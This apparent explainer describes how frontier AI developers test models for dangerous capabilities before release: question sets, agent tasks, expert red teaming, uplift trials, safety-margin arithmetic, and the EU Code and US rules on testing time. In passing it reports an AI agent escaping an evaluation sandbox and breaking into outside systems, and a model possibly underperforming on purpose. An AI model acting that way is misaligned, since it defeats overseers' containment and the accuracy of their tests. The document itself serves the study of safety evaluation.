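# Quick and Thorough Tests for Dangerous AI Capabilities Before Release

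## How AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities before release

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, usually run a set of these tests before releasing a major new model. They may also let it be tested by outside evaluators, which are organisations independent of the developer, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and by government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, who gets access to it, and what protections to put in place.

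The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual testing domains in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Testers check whether a model could help someone make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether it could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and whether it could do AI research on its own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and escape their control.

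*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. A high score on a virology exam therefore does not by itself make a model dangerous. The danger depends on who is using the model and what they already have, since a state laboratory starts with far more knowledge and equipment than a novice with a web browser. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) use the term "harmful capability uplift" for the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives a user beyond what conventional tools already allow. Danger in this sense is separate from misbehaviour, because even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if its user intends harm.

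Developers tie test results to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking accounts. Because tests measure ability imperfectly, a developer may decide to act at a score below the level it thinks dangerous, and the gap between the two is its safety margin.

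### From training to launch

Developers save a series of versions of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers watch simple indicators from early on, such as how well the model predicts scientific text, and test the model more closely when an indicator jumps.

Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely, because early signs of the model's strength had worried the company. It had never taken this step before. Internal use began on 24 February, according to the model's system card (April 2026). A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release.

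Testing then covered several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on multiple snapshots and reported the highest score. Expert sessions and trials with human participants take longer, so the company ran those on an earlier snapshot and used automated scores to argue that the released model had comparable abilities. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested for cyber, chemical and biological, manipulation and loss-of-control risks.

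Specialists wrote up the findings, colleagues commented, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe low but limited the model to a small number of partners working on cyber defence, because in testing the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. The limited release came on 7 April, 42 days after staff got the early version. In the card, Anthropic also acknowledges oversights, discovered late in the process, that could have led it to underestimate the model.

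In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a limited group first and widens access later. Anthropic's more recent models combine wide and narrow access from the start. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to everyone and has strict filters on biology and hacking, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement in November.

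Developers keep changing a model until close to launch, so testers who start early examine a version the public will never use, while those who wait for the final checkpoint have only days or weeks to test it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often got the final checkpoint shortly before release. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports tests throughout training and says outside evaluators used an early snapshot to check what the model refuses to do.

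Early testing would have few drawbacks if developers could show that nothing important changed afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum describes attempts to show this with automated measurements but says the techniques are not yet reliable. This uncertainty affected the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, in which experts worked mostly with an earlier helpful-only snapshot that Anthropic suspected had somewhat worse scientific judgment than the final model. The company found similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly reduced confidence.

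### The kinds of test and how long they take

The durations below are rough, and writing a new test from scratch adds to them.

| Kind of test | Usual duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Hours | Repeated runs, automatic scoring |
| Agent tasks | Days | Setting up tools and a sealed computing environment, long runs, reading the logs |
| Expert probing | Days to weeks | Finding specialists, their sessions with the model, written assessments |
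| Custom elicitation or further training | Weeks | Studying failures, building better prompts and tools, retraining, testing again |
| Human uplift trials | Months | Recruiting participants, running the groups, expert grading |

A full assessment combines several of these tests. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can compare a new model with older ones within days, mostly using automated tests. It estimates that assessing a model near a capability threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings show that more testing is needed.

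Question sets are the easiest way to find out what a model knows. In biology, one of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice set that includes images. Human experts averaged 0.22 on it, and in Anthropic's testing Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Other sets test more practical knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one built around errors that people encounter in laboratory work. Such scores are most useful for comparing models. If a new model does consistently worse than one that the developer already judged safe, the developer can reasonably infer that it adds little risk. Once models score far above experts, however, further gains provide little information about how close they are to a threshold.

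Agent tasks test whether a model can apply its knowledge over many steps. The tester gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and a goal to reach without further help. Two of Anthropic's biology tasks require a complete design of a process for acquiring a pathogen, which reveals when a model knows each fact but loses track of the task partway through. METR summarises performance on similar tasks, mostly in software, as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

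Automatic scoring of long tasks can be wrong, and checking it takes time that a hurried tester may not have. Another test for Claude Mythos 5.1 asked models to design DNA fragments that would evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic came to doubt the scoring, which could pass designs that would never yield a working virus and reject approaches that might. It plans to drop the test.

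Specialists catch mistakes that a scoring program misses. In expert red teaming, they spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help out of a model and then judge what they received. More than a dozen tested Claude Mythos Preview this way and rated its help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The median rating from biology and chemistry experts was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. Their comments were at least as informative as the ratings. Anthropic reports that the model tended to propose over-complicated plans, stated speculation as confidently as established procedure, and rarely challenged a user's flawed premise, none of which a multiple-choice exam would have shown. However, expert panels are small, and their members can disagree widely. Of three chemistry experts who rated Claude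 Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a 0.

When a model fails a test, the tester has to find out whether it lacks the ability or whether it refused, misread the prompt or had poor tools. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Without it, a test may produce a false negative, missing a dangerous ability the model has. The basic method is to read through the failures, fix whatever looks fixable and run the test again. A more demanding method is to train the model further on material from the domain. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says this gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. A failure that persists after elicitation is stronger evidence that the model lacks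 the ability. For example, better prompts and tools partly fixed some of Claude Mythos 5.1's errors in biology, but the model still lacked original ideas. Anthropic relied on this finding when it concluded that the model could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

All of these tests examine the model or an expert's opinion of it. A human uplift trial instead measures the model's effect on people by comparing how well they do a task with and without its help. In one exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, five teams of a biologist and an AI specialist had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so without a comparison group the exercise could not measure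 how much the model had helped.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in a controlled trial. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 working hours over three days to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve had the new model, ten had an older one, and six had only the internet. Graders marked each procedure against a 96-point scheme with 18 possible critical failures, any of which would have ruined the attempt. A trial this small can detect a large effect but may miss a moderate one.

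That trial tested only written work. Researchers can also test whether participants can carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory, which takes far longer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one such study, in which novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure with either AI help or the internet alone. The two kinds of test can give different results. CSIS cites a study in which a model greatly improved novices' written protocols and a 153-person laboratory trial in which AI had no significant effect on completing the work.

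### What "quick" and "thorough" mean

A preliminary evaluation is a quick, partial test that usually uses existing tasks with little tuning, and the testers expect that they may have to revise it. In a thorough evaluation, the testers have time to adapt the tasks, draw out the model's best performance, repeat runs and check the scoring. The two kinds of evaluation differ in calendar time, staff effort, computing budget and depth of access to the model, and more of one does not always mean more of the others.

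The computing budget is the easiest part of a test to increase without adding days to the schedule. In one task, Claude Mythos 5.1 had two hours and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to design RNA sequences. In a variant, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts to learn from. Anthropic ran eight attempts under each condition. A tester with enough hardware could run all eight at the same time and finish the longer variant in about a day.

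Testers' access to a model limits what they can do with their time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds such things as the probabilities behind each word and the option of further training. White-box access covers the model's full internal workings. They treat separately the information a developer shares about training data, safeguards and its own results. An evaluator who has two months with a filtered public version and a cap on requests may never learn whether the model can do a task it refuses, or collect enough runs for a firm statistical result. Conversely, permission to retrain a model is of little use to a team that has only three days.

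People disagree about how much access outside researchers should get. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive.

### Three views on testing before release

Some think quick tests are enough for a release decision if the developer adds safeguards well before scores reach the dangerous level. Others want evaluators to have a guaranteed minimum period with the model before launch, such as the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. A third group, including Apollo Research, would separate thorough testing from launch dates and have evaluators examine models throughout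 development.

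## The case for relying on quick tests with a safety margin

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it is safely below a dangerous level of capability, not exactly how capable it is. When the model is far below that level, a rough measurement is enough. People who favour quick tests would therefore run them often and keep slow tests for models that reach a trigger score set well below the danger level.

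Frequent releases strengthen the case for quick tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Developers cannot run a months-long trial before every update, and for most updates it would reveal little. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might instead run such trials periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, then apply the findings to models of similar ability.

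Hard tests also measure weak models poorly. If a model scores close to zero on a test of expert-level skill, the tester cannot tell whether the model has improved since the last version. An easier test still shows the improvement and gives an earlier warning.

A false negative may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while a false alarm only adds a few weeks of unnecessary testing. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may therefore prefer to send too many models for further testing. A low trigger score has this effect, producing many false alarms but fewer false negatives.

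Frequent testing also limits how much a model's capabilities can change between measurements. A developer that runs a modest test every month has at most a month of unmeasured progress, while one that runs an excellent test every year may have eleven months of it.

### How the published schemes work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In cyber, for example, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

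Before release, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on every model the framework covers. These are automated tests of abilities that stand in for the dangerous ones. The company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. If the scores are low, the committee may recommend no further action. If it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends safeguards. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

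A high score therefore leads to a deep dive only if the committee asks for one. The committee can skip it by treating the threshold as crossed. OpenAI's framework gives no figures for its indicative thresholds, so a reader cannot calculate how much margin they leave.

OpenAI tries to keep the quick tests from underestimating what a model can do. It uses the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, adds that some of the tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has.

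OpenAI's Astra model went through both quick and thorough testing in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that a few days of internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out Critical cyber ability. OpenAI immediately tightened its controls on the model and continued testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days after the first announcement,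 concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, confirming the concern raised by the quick tests.

OpenAI's trigger is a fixed score, whereas Anthropic formerly used the amount of change since its last full assessment. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if its gains on automated tests matched at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that converts better performance into the extra training computation that would have produced it. It also qualified once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used elapsed time for this second condition because it had no good way to measure those improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further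 testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

A model can become more dangerous without being retrained, as people find better ways to use it. The calendar rule covers this case, which a trigger based only on scores would miss.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. Staff mapped the likely routes to harm, ran tests with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how far scores would rise before the next round of testing. The company aimed to finish the assessment and decide within about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If Anthropic could not show that a model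 was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

The company dropped this two-level scheme when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its released models, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic does not tie these reports to launches, and a launch requires a separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must also approve a report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers'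 models already pose.

Anthropic puts no number on "significantly more capable", so its staff now use judgment instead of a fourfold rule. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The new policy still sets a fixed limit of six months between reports.

Google DeepMind ties its safety margin to the interval between tests. In its Frontier Safety Framework, it defines a "critical capability level" for each danger and designs early-warning tests to show when a model might reach that level before the next round of testing. In the first version, from 2024, it aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the 2025 version, it calls the trigger score an "alert threshold". When a model reaches it, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level,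 with help from outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan, which the company's internal governance councils review and approve.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

Developers can save further work by giving only light tests to a model that scores consistently below one that was safe to release without special safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this comparison a relative capability assessment. Developers can also use it for a model about as capable as one that needed safeguards, if they give the new model the same safeguards.

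Part of the comparison uses general tests of science and reasoning, because scores on these tend to rise with ability in specialised fields. Some developers start with a sample of the questions and run the full set only if the first scores are high. Others exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computation, unless the models have a worrying speciality. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to models it derives from others. If it compresses or fine-tunes a model that stayed below the High level, or trains a smaller model to imitate such a model, the result ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.

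If a new model outscores all the older ones, the next step depends on how close it is to a threshold. If it is far below the threshold, a modest gain is acceptable, because the model would still be well short of dangerous even if the tests had underestimated it by a lot. If it is closer, testers move on to what the Frontier Model Forum calls bottleneck assessments. These test for a particular ability that experts believe would remove an obstacle to serious harm, such as the practical laboratory skill that most novices lack. If the model seems able to remove every obstacle the experts can identify, testers may simulate a large part of an attack to estimate how much the model would help.

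The comparison fails when general scores don't predict the dangerous ability. A model trained mainly on biological sequences might do badly on a general science exam but still help someone design a pathogen. Entirely new abilities cause the same problem. If a model gains a new way of guiding people through laboratory work, the Forum recommends thorough testing even when its general scores are below those of the leading models.

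Comparing the two models' scores can also mislead developers. The new model may score lower because it refuses more questions or deliberately underperforms, or because the tester used worse prompts. Some of the questions may have been in the older model's training data, which would inflate the score that the new model has to stay below.

Even a fair comparison with an earlier model depends on the earlier model's safety verdict still being right. People often find better prompts and tools within months of a release, so a model that was safe at launch may be less safe a year later. The verdict also applies only to the conditions under which the developer released the model. OpenAI therefore requires another review of an existing model if it plans to let users fine-tune it or download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

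The method can also fail when capabilities grow in small steps. If each new model gets only light testing because it is only slightly better than the one before, then after ten releases the latest model may be far more capable than the last one to receive a full assessment. Anthropic's older rule prevented this by measuring the fourfold gain from the last fully assessed model.

### A worked example of a margin

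In a hypothetical example, a developer runs an automated cyber test scored from 0 to 100, and experts believe that a model able to reach 80 with the best prompts and tools would be dangerous. The developer starts slow tests when a model scores 50 on the quick version, leaving a margin of 30 points.

Three things use up those points. First, a skilled attacker could get 12 more points out of the model than the quick test does (the elicitation shortfall). Second, the developer runs the quick test only every three months, while its models gain 3 points a month. Third, development continues during a slow test, which takes one month.

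In the worst case, a model scores just under 50 on the quick test and so does not get the slow test, although its full ability is already about 62. Three months later, the developer's newest version has a full ability of about 71, and its quick test result triggers the slow test. When the slow results arrive a month later, ability has reached 74, which leaves a safety margin of 6 points.

The general rule is that the margin holds as long as

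trigger score + shortfall + monthly growth × (months between quick tests + months for a slow test) < danger level.

In this case, 50 + 12 + 3 × (3 + 1) = 74, which is below 80. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Shortfall | Growth before slow results arrive | Highest ability reached | Room below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 12 | 12 | 74 | 6 |
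| Quick tests every month | 12 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| Quick tests every six months | 12 | 21 | 83 | −3 |
| Growth doubles to 6 points a month | 12 | 24 | 86 | −6 |
| Shortfall is really 20 points | 20 | 12 | 82 | −2 |

Monthly testing doubles the room, which supports the argument for quick, frequent tests. But it doesn't reduce the shortfall, because tests that use the same weak prompts and tools will miss the same abilities every month. The developer can also gain room by lowering the trigger. If growth doubled, the trigger would have to fall below 44, and more models would go to slow testing.

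The calculation assumes steady growth and a known danger level. A sudden jump between two tests could use up the whole margin. If the true danger level were 70, the original margin would already be too small.

Anthropic has had trouble calculating such a margin in practice. Its first policy, from 2023, required a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 review on its policy page, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It could not confidently predict how much room remained, so it relied on past observations and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities grew smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need proper predictions later.

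The same review describes a trade-off between testing often and testing well. Anthropic finished one round of testing three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In the invented example, the longer interval alone uses up the margin. Better elicitation would have to cut the shortfall from 12 points to less than 9 to keep the worst case below the danger level.

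### When weak elicitation is acceptable

The example suggests that a developer can rely on easy tests and weak elicitation only if it will be running full tests, with strong elicitation, by the time a model reaches the danger level.

To meet this condition, a developer has to know roughly how scores on the quick test relate to scores on the full test. The less predictable the relationship, the lower the trigger has to be. A developer whose models may be near the danger level also needs to have the full tests ready, or be prepared to pause until they are.

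Quick tests still need to include some elicitation, because fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools can raise a model's performance by a large and unpredictable amount. A developer that leaves them out cannot choose a sensible safety margin. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts, but judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

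The right margin also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten the filters when it discovers the model is more capable than expected. It cannot do this for copies of the weights that someone has stolen or downloaded, so the margin then has to cover every improvement that outsiders might make.

Astra met the condition for release but probably not for development. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on 3 September, two days after it announced the results of the slower work. But the Critical threshold also applies to models in development, since a very capable model could do harm if someone stole it or it acted without permission. OpenAI had rated its previous models as High, and in its first announcement about Astra, it said the model might already be Critical.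 A trigger with a large enough margin would have prompted the slower work while Astra, or an earlier model, was still clearly below the Critical threshold.

### When every model passes the trigger

Quick tests save work only if some models stay below the trigger. Once every new model exceeds it in every domain, the tests no longer show which models need close attention.

Some domains are already close to this point. OpenAI has treated models as High in cyber since February 2026. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark cannot show whether a later model is stronger. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold in AI research, and that the decision required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

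Outside reviewers may also disagree with a developer about whether a model has passed a trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from the company. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

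The developers' published policies contain a reply to this objection. Once models pass one threshold, the developer keeps the matching safeguards in place for all of them and starts testing for the next threshold. Anthropic, for example, plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those from earlier releases. Developers can then use the quick tests to find out whether a new model needs more protection than they already provide. Relative assessment still works, because a developer can compare the new model with one for which the existing safeguards were enough. When a test becomes too easy, the developer can write a harder one, as OpenAI did with its 20 recent software flaws.

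This is a reasonable answer as long as there is a higher threshold with a usable test and suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not specify safeguards for the Critical level in its 2025 framework, and it committed to halting further development of any model that reached that level until it had specified them. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published while it was still assessing Astra, that it would revise the framework to reflect the capabilities of future models.

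The objection is strongest for the most capable models. OpenAI could not determine Astra's level with its existing automated tests. A developer whose major releases are all near the highest threshold will need slow tests for each one, but quick tests can still save it a lot of work on smaller models, derived models and minor updates.

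## The case for a minimum testing period before release

A developer that decides a model needs slower tests must also decide how long testers will get, often with a launch date already in mind. Supporters of a minimum period object that the launch date then determines how thorough the testing is. If training finishes late, testers get less time, however dangerous the model might be. With a guaranteed period, the developer would delay the launch instead.

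In a hypothetical schedule, an outside team plans 20 working days with a new model: four to adapt its tasks to the model's tools, three to fix bugs, five for a first round of runs, five to study the failures and try again with better prompts, and three to write up the results. The developer finishes the model late and offers only five days. The team can't skip the runs or the write-up, so it runs its old tasks once, without adapting them or studying and retrying the failures.

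Most of the steps skipped in hurried testing would have raised the model's score, because bugs and unnoticed refusals rarely make a weak model succeed. Hurried testing therefore tends to miss dangerous capabilities. It can also exaggerate a danger, for instance when nobody has time to check a faulty scoring program, so extra time sometimes benefits the developer.

A developer that uses a safety margin still needs to test some models thoroughly to find out how much ability its quick test misses. In the earlier worked example, the margin disappeared when the quick test missed 20 points of ability instead of 12.

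### What evaluators can do with more time

Charnock and colleagues treat time as one of three things outside evaluators need, along with access to the model and information about it. The information helps evaluators interpret their results. For example, an evaluator who has seen the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can better judge whether the model failed a question because of those instructions or because it didn't know the answer.

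They write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. A team can get a rough idea of a model's abilities from public benchmarks and existing prompts. It usually has no time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build tools for the particular model or repeat runs that failed. The team can have little confidence in a low score, because it doesn't know how much higher the model would have scored with better testing.

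Evaluators with a month or more can write tests for a specific danger, repair them when they break, and run them enough times to get a reliable average. Charnock and colleagues expect these evaluators to find more hidden abilities as a result, and governments and the public to trust their findings more.

This comparison assumes the number of staff stays the same, so a longer period means more hours of expert work. A rule that counted only days would not guarantee those hours. Four evaluators working for a week put in as many days of work as one evaluator does in a month, although the larger team has less chance to learn from early failures.

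Charnock and colleagues based their categories on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They give good reasons to expect better results from longer access, but they did not test the same model for different lengths of time, so they can't say how much better the results would be.

They also propose three levels of access, to help developers, evaluators and policymakers describe what a test involved.

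| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions and reading the answers | System prompt, list of safeguards, brief statements about the developer's own tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities and further training on the evaluator's own data | Test methods and sample sizes, how much potentially harmful material was in the training data | A significant jump in ability |
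| AL3 | The model's full internal workings | Full internal test reports, transcripts of attempts to misuse the model | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Even people who want evaluators to have much more access, then, would accept fairly basic access for a minor update.

### What a longer period costs

Charnock and colleagues concede that longer access takes up the developer's staff time, because staff have to supervise the evaluators and keep the model secure. Few people have the right experience, and they may be busy. The developer can save some of this effort by appointing one contact person and using standard terms. Longer access may also delay the launch, and the developer may change the model so much during the test that the evaluators assess a different model from the one the public gets.

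The hardest of these problems to solve is that the model changes during testing. A developer can freeze the model for a month, which delays its release by a month, or keep improving it, which weakens the evidence. The developer could also give testers an early version for most of the period and use the last few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version. This works only if the two versions are similar, and developers don't yet have a reliable way to show that.

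Wider access also creates security risks. Someone who can see the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to work out details of its design, and evaluators could leak or misuse methods for getting around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators accounts that expire.

Tests can do harm. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped an evaluation's sealed environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. A longer testing period therefore needs good containment throughout.

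### The EU Code of Practice

The best-known figure for a minimum period comes from the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to give testers enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. The chapter gives 20 business days or more as an example of a period that would suit most risks and kinds of test.

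Twenty business days is four weeks, just beyond the range that Charnock and colleagues consider short. Signatories have to provide time that suits the risk, the test method and how new the method is. This is weaker than a twenty-day requirement, which is how Charnock and colleagues describe it at one point. A developer could defend a shorter period for a simple, established test, and might need to allow a longer one for a new kind of test.

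Under the Code, testers must also try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. Besides time, they need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, engineers to find the bugs and refusals that lower scores, and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

Developers must normally include outside evaluators in the testing, and must give them adequate time and resources too. If a developer starts looking early and still can't find qualified evaluators, it may go ahead without them, but it must treat the missing tests as an added source of uncertainty when it judges the risk.

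Signatories also run quick, "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training computation, and look more closely if the results are worrying. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation. But they can't put a model on the market based on quick tests alone, because they must first complete a full risk assessment.

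The Code doesn't require the 20 days to come right before launch, or testers to spend them on the final version. Developers don't have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply. A company that gives testers early access can therefore follow the Code without postponing its launch.

#### The lighter route for similar models

Developers have fewer duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". To claim this status, a developer compares the new model with a reference model that has completed the full assessment or that went on the market before the Code was published. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

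The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. It must not create a materially different route to harm or have any known feature that would materially raise the risk. Developers may ignore small gains in ability that add no material risk, but they must leave enough margin for measurement error.

If the model qualifies, its developer doesn't need outside evaluators and can skip some reporting, including the six-month updates otherwise required for the most capable models. The Code doesn't expressly excuse the developer from running its own tests, but the developer can reuse earlier work. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

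The exception for older models is a weakness. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody fully assessed it, as long as its developer knows it well and sees no reason to think it is unsafe.

#### The interim report

Signatories must normally give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, a full report on a model by the day of its launch. They can send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith and they promptly supply an interim version.

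In the interim report, the developer has to explain why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it left, what would make the explanation fail, and how it decided to go ahead. It can leave the detailed test results and any reports by outside evaluators for later.

The extra time is for writing, and a developer must still finish its assessment and find the risks acceptable before launch. But the AI Office may not see the detailed evidence until three weeks after launch, when it can no longer prevent the release of a model whose tests were rushed. Even a developer that reports on time may submit the full document on launch day.

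### What is binding in Europe

No law requires the 20 days. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, but developers have two more years to comply for models already on the market by then (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules for new models in 2026 and will gain it for older ones in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

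A developer that gives testers ten days has not automatically broken the law, whether or not it signed the Code. It would have to show that ten days were enough, or that it had met the Act's requirements in some other way. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance either. In practice, the AI Office can use the 20 days as a starting point when it asks a developer to justify a shorter test.

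### State laws and bills in Congress

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a minimum testing time. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), California lets companies design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Disclosure may embarrass a developer that allowed only three days for testing, but it doesn't give the testers more time.

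Some members of Congress want the government to decide whether a model is ready for release. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would rely on independent verification organisations to assess the model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Under the EU Code and the state laws, the developer decides whether it has tested enough, so it can launch on schedule even when testing runs late. If it needed a regulator's approval, it would have to wait until the regulator was satisfied. Testers could then get the time they needed without a law setting a minimum number of days.

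A minimum testing period works only if approval doesn't become automatic after a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal with that flaw. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but it couldn't block them, and developers could launch if it failed to finish in time. Such a deadline sets a maximum testing period rather than a minimum, and the requirement would be weaker if CAISI had fewer staff.

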